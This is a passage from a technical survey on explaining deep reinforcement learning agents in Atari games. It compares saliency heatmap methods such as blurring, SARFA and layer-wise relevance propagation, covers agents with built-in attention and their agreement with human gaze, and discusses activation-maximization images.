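Now suppose that blurring a different spot adds 0.8 to every logit. The score is ½ × 3 × 0.64 = 0.96, more than twice as high, so this spot would be brighter on the heatmap. Yet blurring it has no effect on what the agent does. A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the action probabilities stay the same. Training the policy does not discourage such shifts because they leave these probabilities unchanged.

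One remedy is to compare the probabilities instead, which gives 0.057 for the first spot and zero for the second. Greydanus and colleagues tried this but kept the logits because they produced sharper maps.

The problem is harder for Q-values, because a shift that affects all actions equally means that the agent's prospects have become better or worse whatever it does next. As Huber, Limmer and André point out, each output of a DQN combines how good the state is with how good the action is, and researchers often ignore this when they read the heatmaps.

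The value of the state usually accounts for nearly all of a Q-value. In Seaquest, Wang and colleagues measured an average state value of about 15 and an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best Q-values. Suppose the two best actions are worth 15.04 and 15.00. Covering one object lowers both values by 0.3, and covering another lowers only the best action's value, by 0.05. A heatmap that scores objects by the drop in the best action's Q-value gives the first object a score six times as high, although only covering the second changes which action is best.

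### SARFA, a score for one action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) proposed a score called SARFA ("specific and relevant feature attribution") to deal with this. Its main example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the plan, but removing it from the board makes every white move much worse, so both earlier methods highlight it.

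SARFA first applies a softmax to the Q-values, which gives the chosen action $\hat a$ a share $P(s,\hat a)$. The first ingredient of the score is the drop in this share after the perturbation:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

If all Q-values move together, $\Delta p$ is zero, and the white queen no longer counts.

The second ingredient deals with perturbations that mainly affect other actions. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the remaining ones before and after the perturbation, and measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$. It converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means no difference, and combines the two ingredients with a harmonic mean:

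$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

A harmonic mean of two numbers is low if either number is low. The next table shows the scores for the example above, with the three numbers now treated as Q-values, and adds a third perturbation that raises only the third action's Q-value.

| New outputs after the perturbation | Half the squared change | Object-masking score | SARFA |
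|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.9, −0.8): chosen action becomes worse | 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| (2.8, 1.3, −0.2): everything rises by 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.8 | 0 |
| (2.0, 0.5, 2.0): third action catches up | 4.5 | 0 | 0.41 |

SARFA handles the second row as intended. In the third row, the perturbation does not change the Q-value of the chosen action, and Puri and colleagues want a low score in such cases. $K$ does fall to 0.51, but $\Delta p$ is 0.34 because the third action takes softmax probability from the first, and the score is about the same as in the first row. It is debatable whether a low score would be right. If the covered region made the third action unattractive, it is part of the reason the agent chose the first.

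SARFA scores also depend on the scale of the Q-values. In the Seaquest example, SARFA correctly ranks the second object above the first, but gives the second object a score of only about 0.02, even though covering it reverses the decision. SARFA scores can be compared within a frame, but comparisons between games mean little.

Most of the evidence for SARFA comes from chess. Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the pieces that matter for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles. SARFA's ranking of the pieces matched the majority's choices with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, and the earlier methods did worse. Removing a piece that the players had considered irrelevant left the figure at 0.92. Huber, Limmer and André object that such a test measures agreement with human reasoning, which may differ from the agent's. The version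 of Stockfish in these tests also chooses moves by searching ahead with a heuristic evaluation, so the results are weak evidence about neural networks. For Atari, the paper shows only example frames from Greydanus and colleagues' agents. The SARFA maps highlight smaller regions, but nobody checked whether the agents used those regions.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge further limits of their method. It works by removing features, so it cannot show that an empty square mattered. It also scores each feature separately, so it misses the effects of combinations. Unless the user excludes them, it will also remove pieces the game requires, such as a king in chess or a paddle in Pong, and evaluate the agent on the resulting state.

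### Sending the score back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does not alter the screen at all. It runs the network once, keeps all the activations and divides the output $f(x)$ among the units of the layer below, then among the units of the layer below that, and so on down to the pixels. Each step preserves the total, so the pixel scores $R_p$ add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

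If the Q-value is 12, the pixel scores sum to 12.

The rule for dividing a unit's relevance is a choice. A widely used one treats excitatory and inhibitory connections separately. Let $a_j$ be the activations of the lower layer, $w_{jk}$ the weights leading to unit $k$, and $R_k$ the relevance of that unit. Then

$$R_j = \sum_k \left(\alpha \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+} - \beta \frac{a_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^-}\right) R_k$$

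where $w^+$ keeps only the positive weights and $w^-$ only the negative ones. As *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) explains, the total stays the same from layer to layer when $\alpha - \beta = 1$. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the simplest case, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which ignores inhibition.

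A unit with a relevance of 2 might have three inputs, with activations 2, 3 and 1 and weights 1, 1 and −3. The inputs then contribute 2, 3 and −3, which add up to 2.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 1.6 | 2.4 | −2 | 2 |
| Strongest input only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last row illustrates the idea behind the selective variant of LRP that Huber, Schiller and André introduced in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019). Ordinary LRP gives some relevance to every input that helped, so after several layers many pixels have a little. The selective variant follows only the strongest activations, so fewer pixels get a score and the map is easier to read. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*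 (2020) later combined LRP maps with short video summaries of an agent's play, because a heatmap covers only one decision and a summary does not show what information the agent used.

All three rows of the table add up to 2, so we can't use conservation to determine which rule is right. The same network and frame can produce a diffuse map, a map with negative areas or a map with a few bright dots, depending on the rule. LRP also has the problem described above when the output is a Q-value. In the Seaquest example, it would distribute a total of 15.04 over the screen, although a difference of 0.04 decides the action.

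### Cost, detail and typical failures

| Method | Runs of the network per heatmap | Finest detail | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | One forward, one backward | Single pixels | Reflects tiny changes that the game could not produce |
| Blur | 257 forward for an 80 × 80 frame | Patches some ten pixels wide | Creates blurry screens that never occur in play |
| Object masking | Up to $2k$ forward for $k$ objects | Whole objects | Misses anything without a template |
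| SARFA | Same as the perturbation it uses | Same as the perturbation it uses | Cannot score empty space |
| LRP | One forward, one backward | Single pixels | Map depends on the chosen rule |

Blurring takes 257 runs of the network per frame, one for each of 16 × 16 blurred spots and one on the normal frame. A heatmap video of 2,000 frames requires about half a million runs, whereas the Jacobian and LRP need 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes. But blurring works on any agent that accepts an image and returns numbers, while the Jacobian and LRP need access to the network's internals.

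The maps from perturbation methods also depend on settings such as the width of the blur. Huber, Limmer and André, who compared five of these methods in a numerical benchmark, note that researchers often adjust the settings by hand until the maps look reasonable. A map that looks reasonable may still misrepresent the network, and tuning the settings this way makes such errors harder to notice.

Because gradients and blurs both involve unrealistic images, a gradient map may reflect a sensitivity that never affects play, and a blur may change the output just because the input is strange. Painting over an object is safer when the game itself could remove it. For example, frames from Ms. Pac-Man often show corridors without pellets, but never a maze without Ms. Pac-Man.

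### What Greydanus and colleagues saw in their maps

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents for Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, made heatmap videos of three episodes of 2,000 frames each, and noted what stood out. In each game the maps changed their view of what the agent was doing. They did not count how often a pattern occurred, and their accounts of the agents' strategies are best taken as interpretations that still need testing.

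The Pong agent often won points with a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent could not return. From ordinary video, the researchers thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top, but they changed their minds after seeing the heatmaps. Before the shot, only the agent's own paddle scored highly, and they took this as a sign that the agent had overfit to this opponent. After the shot, the bright area moved to the ball, and they reasoned that the paddles no longer mattered.

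A bright ball in the critic's map after the shot is plausible, because the agent is about to win a point. The actor's map is harder to interpret. If neither paddle can alter the outcome, the agent's actions don't matter, and a bright ball in the actor's map would mean only that the logits changed.

In Space Invaders, the researchers could not tell from video whether the agent aimed at individual aliens or just fired at dense groups. The actor's heatmap highlighted a particular alien, then the critic's did, and then the agent shot it. The researchers interpreted this as a sophisticated aiming strategy in which the agent tracks a target. The area above the ship was also often bright in both maps, perhaps because it shows whether the ship has cover or a clear shot. The sequence is consistent with aiming, but an alien that happens to be in the line of fire might also light up without any tracking.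 Moving the alien and recording whether the ship follows would help distinguish tracking from coincidence.

The Breakout maps surprised the researchers most. They had expected the site of a future tunnel to be bright from early in the game. Instead, the critic's map was fairly dim, and 20 frames later the far left of the wall was bright and stayed bright for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame and leaves it just as abruptly.

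The map only partly supports this reading. The bright area belongs to the critic, so it shows that the value estimate had become sensitive to those bricks, but not that the actor had begun to aim at them. The score is also proportional to the square of a blur's effect on the value estimate, so if that effect triples, the brightness increases ninefold, and a gradual change could look sudden. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, later tested claims of this sort by changing the game, in one case by reflecting Breakout's brick wall, and concluded that heatmaps are better for exploring an agent's behavior than for explaining it.

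Heatmaps of the current frame also leave out the agent's memory. Greydanus and colleagues made a first attempt to include it by shrinking the LSTM's cell state by 1% and measuring the change in the policy. The effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle in Pong and Breakout, but had no clear pattern in Space Invaders. They cautioned that the agent might simply be most sensitive to any disturbance just before the ball arrives.

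There is some evidence that the method works when the correct answer is known. The researchers added pixels that indicated a good action, and the maps clearly distinguished agents that relied on these hints from agents that could not. In a survey, the maps also changed students' opinions about which agent was more robust. But an artificial cue in a fixed corner is much easier to recognize than a strategy such as aiming.

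### How the maps change during training

Greydanus and colleagues also saved copies of each agent every ten million frames and computed heatmaps for all of them on the same screens.

| Game | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Bright nearly everywhere, then mostly the paddle and ball | Actor: ball and paddle. Critic: also the upper left corner, where the agent tunnels |
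| Space Invaders | Bright nearly everywhere, then the ship and the shield in front of it | Individual aliens, including the valuable ship at the top |
| Pong | Both paddles and the ball about equally | Slightly more on the ball |

Greydanus and colleagues interpreted the Space Invaders heatmaps from the middle of training as a sign that the agent was firing upward without aiming and trying to stay alive. In a blog post about the project, Greydanus adds that the Pong agent came to ignore the opponent during the kill shot. All the screens came from games played by the finished agents, so maps from different stages of training can be compared. However, the half-trained networks were responding to situations they might rarely have reached in their own games, such as a Breakout wall with a finished tunnel.

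Lapuschkin and colleagues measured the same process with LRP. They trained a Breakout agent six times and, at each stage, divided the average relevance of an object's pixels by the average relevance of all pixels on the screen. A value of 1 means that the object's pixels are as relevant as the average pixel. The ball became prominent first, then the paddle, and finally the corners of the field where the agent digs its tunnels. This is a better basis for a general claim than a few selected frames, because it uses six runs and a defined measure. The order roughly agrees with the one Greydanus and colleagues saw.

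### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses the same three groups of methods. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) mainly used LRP because they found its maps sharper than gradient maps and less computationally demanding than perturbation. They repeated their key results with plain gradients, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the input.

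The way researchers use the maps has changed more. Beylier and colleagues label the pixels of 50 game screens by object and use LRP to find the units in the last hidden layer that carry at least 90% of the relevance. They trace these units back to the pixels and add up the scores for each object. Instead of interpreting individual pictures, they can then follow a short list of numbers, such as 60% for the bricks in Breakout, throughout training and compare them between agents.

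They did this with ten agents for each of four algorithms: the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO, and DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the spread of possible returns as well as their average. At first, relevance in all the Breakout agents shifted from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle, before the agents scored much higher. Later, the share of relevance on the bricks rose back to about 60% in the DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed near 20% in the A2C and PPO agents. The researchers attribute part of the difference to the store of past moves that DQN and QR-DQN learn from.

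Such a percentage is hard to interpret by itself because adding up pixels favours large objects, and the brick wall is much larger than the ball. Lapuschkin and colleagues' ratio avoids this bias. The comparison between algorithms is safer because all the agents saw the same wall.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play on. The scores of DQN and QR-DQN fell sharply, at some stages of training to almost nothing, while those of A2C and PPO hardly changed. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had received little relevance, had no measurable effect on any agent's score. These results confirmed that the heatmaps had identified which agents depended on the look of the bricks. The test does not show what the DQN agents used the bricks for, since a new colour might disrupt the network's estimates in many ways unrelated to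 choosing where to aim.

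## Agents with attention built in

A heatmap computed after training depends on choices such as the width of a blur or the propagation rule. Some researchers instead build an attention mechanism into the agent, a layer that gives each region of the screen a weight as the agent plays, and draw those weights as a heatmap. The same calculation produces the map and the action, but the map doesn't necessarily explain the action.

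### Soft attention on a small grid

The convolutional layers turn the screen into a grid of positions, each with its own list of numbers. Soft attention splits each list into a key $K_{ij}$, which helps determine the position's weight, and a value $V_{ij}$, which holds the information to pass on. The agent also produces a query $q$, a list as long as the key, and calculates

$$s_{ij} = \sum_c q_c K_{ijc} \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(s_{i'j'})} \qquad a = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} V_{ij}$$

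The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the key matches the query. The softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and the policy receives the weighted sum $a$, called the answer.

In an invented 2 × 2 grid of positions, each key has three numbers: whether there is a ghost, whether there is a pellet, and the column (−1 for left, +1 for right). The query (3, 0, 0) gives the highest score to ghosts in either column, and (3, 0, −2) gives it to ghosts on the left.

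| Position | Key | Score, ghost anywhere | Weight | Score, ghost on the left | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left, empty | (0, 0, −1) | 0 | 0.024 | 2 | 0.047 |
| Top right, ghost | (1, 0, +1) | 3 | 0.476 | 1 | 0.017 |
| Bottom left, ghost | (1, 0, −1) | 3 | 0.476 | 5 | 0.935 |
| Bottom right, pellet | (0, 1, +1) | 0 | 0.024 | −2 | 0.001 |

Suppose each value holds the ghost number and the column number. The second query returns (0.95, −0.96), which means a ghost on the left. The first returns (0.95, 0). The zero is the average of the column numbers for a ghost on the left and a ghost on the right, so the policy can tell that there is a ghost but not where. A heatmap of the weights would show both ghosts in their correct places, even though the policy doesn't receive those positions.

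### An agent with four queries

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built this mechanism into an agent for 57 Atari games. Two convolutional layers and a recurrent convolutional layer turn each colour frame into a 27 × 20 grid with 128 numbers at each position, of which eight form the key and 120 form the value.

Because the weighted sum discards the layout, the agent attaches the same 64 fixed numbers, called the spatial basis, to the key and the value at each position. Each number is a product of two waves, one running down the screen and one across it, for example

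$$S_{ij} = \cos(\pi u i / h)\,\cos(\pi v j / w)$$

where $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the grid and $u$ and $v$ are frequencies. These numbers work as coordinates, like the column number in the small grid.

The queries come from an LSTM that also produces the policy and the value estimate. At each step, a small network converts the LSTM's previous state into four queries of 72 numbers each. Each query, with its own map and answer, is an attention head. Mott and colleagues call the queries "top-down" because they depend on the LSTM's stored state and not on the new frame. The LSTM then receives the four answers along with the queries, the last action and last reward. Its only information about the new frame is the 4 × 184 = 736 numbers in the answers, whereas the grid holds 69,120.

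The bottleneck did not lower the typical score. The table compares the agent with a deeper network without attention or memory. Scores are human-normalized, so 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human tester.

| | Baseline | Attention agent |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all games | 284.5% | 407.1% |
| Mean of all games | 1,479.5% | 1,649.0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 195.9% | 442.8% |
| Breakout | 2,963.5% | 2,284.2% |
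| Chopper Command | 5,885.2% | 12.3% |

The attention agent therefore competes with the baseline on average, but it nearly fails at some games that the baseline plays very well.

To test whether the top-down queries matter, Mott and colleagues trained two variants on seven games. One used a single fixed, learned query, and the other computed the attention weights from the size of each key. Their median scores were 274.7% and 274.5%, against 541.1% for the full agent. The paper reports a significant drop in six of the seven games, but its table shows all three agents level in Enduro. In Seaquest, the fixed-query agent scored 1,435.9% and the top-down agent only 28.2%, although the top-down agent scored 546.5% in the main comparison. Because two results for the same design differ this much, the scores for single games are not very reliable.

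### What the four maps showed

In most games, one or more heads put their weight on the player's character, on enemies, or on the displayed score. Mott and colleagues also describe two less obvious patterns. In the maze games Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, the bright area ran along the corridors ahead of the character and shifted to another path when a ghost appeared. They interpret this as scanning possible future routes. In Breakout and Space Invaders, a head kept its weight on what they call a "trip wire", a spot some distance from the player, and the agent moved when the ball or a bullet crossed it.

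They also separated "what" from "where" in each score, which is the sum of a part from the key's content and a part from the spatial basis. For the bottom-left ghost in the small grid, the query (3, 0, −2) gets 3 from content and 2 from position. In Enduro, one head scanned the horizon and then followed approaching cars, mainly by content. Another stayed on the road just in front of the player's car, mainly by position, and a third followed the player's car and the score display.

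The paper illustrates these patterns with selected sequences and does not count how often they occur, so "scanning" and "trip wire" remain interpretations. In the paper's one intervention, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the Seaquest image at a time and place where no fish ever appears. The agent moved towards it, fired and turned away. Since the fish existed only in the image, the shot did not remove it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that the agent responds to the fish and doesn't just replay a memorized sequence. It is weaker evidence about scanning and trip wires, which the researchers did not test in this way.

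### Rescaling the feature maps

A simpler design keeps the ordinary network and inserts a module that multiplies each position in the feature grid by a weight. *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2018) does this with Rainbow, an improved DQN. Its region-sensitive module computes several sets of weights from the last convolutional layer's 7 × 7 grid, multiplies the grid by each set, and adds up the results. The sum keeps the grid's layout and goes to the dense layers.

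Yang and colleagues point out that stretching a 7 × 7 map over the screen is misleading, because each position in the map depends on 36 × 36 pixels, nine times the area of the tile it would cover. They therefore calculate the gradient of the highest score with respect to the pixels and display the region where it isn't zero.

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, placed a similar module at the same point, between the convolutional and dense layers. Its weights come from the function $\ln(1 + e^x)$ and need not sum to one, because normalizing them lowered the scores. They drew the maps by shading the entire patch behind each position in proportion to its weight, which shows how large an area each weight refers to, but the maps are coarse.

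They also built a "dense" version whose positions depend on smaller patches. It needs so much memory that they had to sum over all positions after the module. The table gives mean scores for five agents per game, trained with PPO.

| Game | Network without the module | Module added | Dense version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
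| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

The module does not lower the score, hence the "free lunch" in the title. The Space Invaders gain is uncertain, since the standard deviation is 13,230. The dense version gives crisp maps but plays worse in most games. Summation seems to cause much of the loss, because the coarse version also played worse when Nikulin and colleagues added summation to it. Unlike Mott and colleagues, they did not attach coordinates to the values before summing, so it is unclear whether sharp maps have to lower scores this much.

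### Attention over learned keys and over patches

In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2018) apply attention to learned keys instead of locations on the screen. Their agent has 20 keys for each action, each paired with a fixed return between −25 and 25. The agent compares its hidden activations with the keys to weight the returns, and the Q-value is their weighted average. For instance, weights of 0.7 on a return of 20 and 0.3 on a return of −5 give a Q-value of 12.5.

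A second network, trained to reconstruct screens from hidden activations, can turn a key into an image of the situations the key represents. In Ms. Pac-Man the images showed yellow blobs in various places, and Annasamy and Sycara suspected that the agent had memorized positions of its character. They then chose actions by comparing each image with the current screen. These actions matched the agent's own about 31% of the time, against about 11% for random choice, so the images capture only part of the agent's behavior.

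Changing the game gave clearer evidence of memorization. When Annasamy and Sycara put an extra pellet next to a route from training, the agent passed it by. When they turned the triangular formation of alien ships in Space Invaders upside down, the agent still fired from the far left, as it had in training, and failed to clear the ships.

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) use hard selection instead of soft weights. Their agent cuts the image into overlapping patches, and each patch distributes one unit of weight among all patches. The agent adds up the weight each patch receives and keeps the few patches with the highest totals. A small controller gets only the positions of these patches. Ordinary gradient training can't handle this selection, so they used an evolutionary algorithm. The agent has fewer than 4,000 parameters and was tested on two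 non-Atari games. It averaged 914 in a car-racing game, where 900 counts as solved, and 1,125 in a fireball-dodging game, where the threshold is 750.

### Comparisons with human gaze

Attention maps look persuasive when they highlight what a person would look at, and eye tracking can measure how well the two match. *Atari-HEAD* (2019) is a dataset of eye movements and actions from people playing 20 Atari games. The games advanced nearly frame by frame, so the players had time to look around, and their scores far exceeded the human scores in earlier papers.

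Nikulin and colleagues compared their maps with this dataset. One of their measures, the shuffled AUC, tests whether a map gives higher values to points where players looked in that frame than to points where they looked in other frames. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also retrained the region-sensitive module with PPO, which allows a comparison of two attention agents.

| Game | Score, region-sensitive | Score, Free-Lunch | Gaze agreement, region-sensitive | Gaze agreement, Free-Lunch |
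|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 605 | 624 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Enduro | 3,851 | 5,094 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,943 | 5,421 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Seaquest | 1,670 | 2,440 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Space Invaders | 2,562 | 9,359 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The Free-Lunch agent has the higher mean score and the lower agreement in every game, though two other measures of agreement give the opposite order in Enduro. Nikulin and colleagues conclude that all their models beat chance, but the Seaquest figure and the dense version's 0.42 in Space Invaders are both below chance.

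Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, reported a closer link between gaze and skill. They made heatmaps for ordinary PPO agents with the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, and compared them with the output of a network trained on eye-tracking data to predict where a person would look on each screen. Over six games, the correlation between the heatmaps and the predicted gaze rose from 0.17 before the agents were trained to 0.32 afterwards, and within each game it rose with the score.

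That is weak evidence that human-like attention makes agents play better, because anything that changes steadily during training would also correlate with the score. However, Guo and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.63 between score and agreement across agents trained with different algorithms.

They then examined the frames just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps agreed with human gaze less than usual, and the researchers inferred that the agent had overlooked something important. In Ms. Pac-Man, agreement was higher than usual. In one frame, both the agent's map and the human one highlighted the character and the ghost, but the agent still ran into the ghost. *CR-Eyes* (2026), a model of how players sample the screen, is a similar case. It picks out the player's character as important but plays badly.

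### Plausibility and faithfulness

Agreement with human gaze measures plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to people. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the network computes, and an explanation can have either property without the other. For example, someone could train an attention layer to reproduce human gaze while the later layers make no use of the highlighted objects. The attention map would then be highly plausible but would not show what the network uses to choose its actions.

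Conversely, an accurate map may look wrong. Guo and colleagues report that people rarely look at their own character, probably because they already know where it is, whereas a network may need to read its position from every frame. When they raised the discount factor in Breakout to 0.9999, the heatmap's bright area moved from the ball to the display of remaining lives. The new heatmap matched human gaze less closely, but it may accurately describe an agent that gives great weight to distant rewards.

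Eye tracking also records human attention incompletely, since people use peripheral vision and memory. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore trains an attention network to select the features that help predict a player's next action, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on gaze. The action-based maps give a human standard tied more closely to decisions, but they still don't show what a particular agent computes.

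### Do the weights explain the action?

The first difficulty is that a highlighted position may carry information about something that was elsewhere on the screen. In Mott and colleagues' agent, neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart, but each depends on a 36 × 36 pixel patch of the current frame. The recurrent layer also mixes neighbouring positions at every step, so information could in principle cross all 20 columns in 19 steps, a little over a second of play.

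*Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) reports that attention maps from Mott and colleagues' design look random in Atlantis and James Bond, and attributes this to convolutional layers that distort the spatial layout. Its own agent preserves the layout and produces sharper maps. The paper acknowledges that interpretability has no standard benchmark and bases its claim on how clear the maps look, which is again a test of plausibility.

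Later layers can also ignore or amplify what the attention layer passes on. If a module multiplies one position by 0.2 and the next layer multiplies it by 5, the position looks dark on the map but has its full effect. A position with a weight of 2 looks bright, but it has no effect if the next layer's connection to it is zero. This is a serious problem for the modules of Yang and of Nikulin, because the dense layers have separate connections to every position.

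Mott and colleagues' agent is less exposed to this problem because it adds up all positions before any later layer can treat them separately. A large value could still make up for a small weight, so Mott and colleagues tested the agent with every weight below a tenth of the highest set to zero. It scored 88% of its original result in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, all within about one standard error of no change. The dark areas therefore contribute little in these games. They also made blur heatmaps of the agent in Ms. Pac-Man. Blurring the area highlighted by one head mostly affected the policy, while blurring the paths scanned by another mostly affected the value estimate.

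Neither check shows how the agent uses the information it attends to. If a head attends to a ghost, the agent might be fleeing it, chasing it or estimating its future score. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story". To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to move the ghost and record the agent's action. Atrey and colleagues found that few papers that make such claims include an experiment of this kind.

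Among the Atari agents, Mott and colleagues' design is least open to these objections, because all visual information has to pass through the weighted sum and they tested the dark areas. SSINet, a method that Saulières describes, includes a similar test in its training, where the mask should keep as little of the screen as possible while the agent behaves as before. Tang and colleagues' agent goes further, since its controller receives nothing from the patches the agent drops. But every patch affects which ones the agent keeps, so a change in a dropped patch can still alter the action.

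## Images generated to show what an agent responds to

An algorithm can generate an image that excites a chosen unit or output of an agent's network. Heatmaps and attention maps mark parts of screens the agent has already seen, but generated images can in principle reveal responses to situations that never came up in play. The images are often unrecognizable, and most of the research has gone into making them recognizable.

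### Activation maximization

Activation maximization keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image instead. If $a(x)$ is the response of the chosen unit to image $x$, the goal is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big)$$

where $R$ is a penalty on implausible images and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The algorithm usually starts from random noise. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the expression in brackets, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

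$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x \big(a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big)$$

The step size is $\eta$. This is gradient ascent, the same calculation as in a gradient heatmap but applied many times over.

Without a penalty, gradient ascent can produce an image dominated by pixels that each barely affect the unit. Suppose a unit's response is $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.01x_3$, with pixels between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent would set the first pixel to 1, the second to 0 and the third to 1, although the third adds only 0.01. A DQN's input has 28,224 pixel values. If 20,000 of them had weights of 0.01, together they would add 200 to the response, while the first pixel would add 3. The resulting image would produce a very large response but look nothing like the game. Researchers call such an image a fooling example.

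An L1 penalty helps by lowering the score in proportion to each pixel's brightness. At a strength of 0.1, the first pixel still gains 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 and stays bright, while the third loses 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09 and goes dark. Total variation penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth areas. Jitter shifts the image by a few pixels between steps, which removes patterns that work only at one exact position. A learned image prior adds information about what a Pong screen looks like, which the other three methods lack. A second network, trained on frames from the game, generates the image, and the search adjusts that network's input instead of the pixels.

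### The Atari Zoo

Petroski Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, released a collection of trained agents so that others could study them without training their own. It covers 55 games and seven algorithms. DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X learn Q-values, A2C and IMPALA are actor-critic methods, and ES and Deep GA are evolutionary methods, which change the weights at random and favour changes that raise the score. All the agents use the same three-layer convolutional design as DQN, so researchers can compare units at the same depth. For the five algorithms the team trained itself, the collection also includes copies of each agent saved earlier in training.

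The accompanying software connects the agents to Lucid, a library for visualizing neural networks. Petroski Such and colleagues optimized a stack of four 84 × 84 screens, starting from noise. They mostly used jitter alone, but added total variation and L1 penalties for some images, and tuned some settings by hand.

In the first layer, the images for DQN and Rainbow looked like edge detectors. A first-layer filter multiplies pixels by weights, so the image that activates it most is essentially a picture of those weights and adds little to viewing them directly. Results from deeper layers were mixed. In Freeway, one of three Rainbow units in the dense layer seemed to respond to the lanes of the road. In Pong, images for the last convolutional layer showed vertical lines and small ball-like objects, though the researchers cautioned that these "evocative appearances" needed further work. In Seaquest,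 an image for one of Rainbow's outputs seemed to show the submarine's location and the seabed, but images for DQN's Q-values showed nothing recognizable.

The software can also search real screens by running the agent, recording where a filter's response peaks, and cutting out the patch of the screen that produced the peak. The researchers used this method to confirm that one unit in an Ape-X agent responds to the submarine in Seaquest. One first-layer filter in Rainbow always peaked at the same place on the screen, perhaps as a reference point for locating other things, and another responded to blinking objects, including the oxygen meter when it runs low.

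Synthetic images and real patches sometimes support each other. For one Rainbow unit in the last convolutional layer, the synthetic image contained objects that blink between frames, and the real patches showed the submarine blinking just before it ran out of oxygen. For another unit, the synthetic image was hard to interpret, but the patches showed the submarine near the surface of the water. Neither method shows whether a unit affects the agent's actions.

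### Clouds of colour

In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) tried activation maximization on a DQN agent with total variation, blurring, jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping, and got images far from anything in the game. They concluded that the network's features are not complex enough to reconstruct a meaningful screen.

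The most persistent attempt to make the method work was on a CoinRun agent, trained with PPO for about two billion steps. For an image classifier, the same technique produces detailed textures and shapes. For the CoinRun agent, it gave recognizable results only in the first layer and "featureless clouds of color" after that. The researchers tried four kinds of remedy:

- They increased and decreased the jitter. They considered rotation and scaling less suitable, because CoinRun never shows its objects rotated or resized.
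- The clouds tended towards pure black, white, red and other extreme colours, so they added a penalty on the first layer's activations. The extreme areas shrank, but the images were no clearer.
- They changed the objective, for example by asking for an image whose activations match those of a reference screen, or by maximizing combinations of channels instead of single ones.
- They retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated object graphics, added noise to the screens, and briefly tried adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it.

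None of this noticeably improved the images. But when the same researchers looked for real screens that strongly activated the agent's channels, many channels clearly responded to coins, buzzsaws or the ends of platforms.

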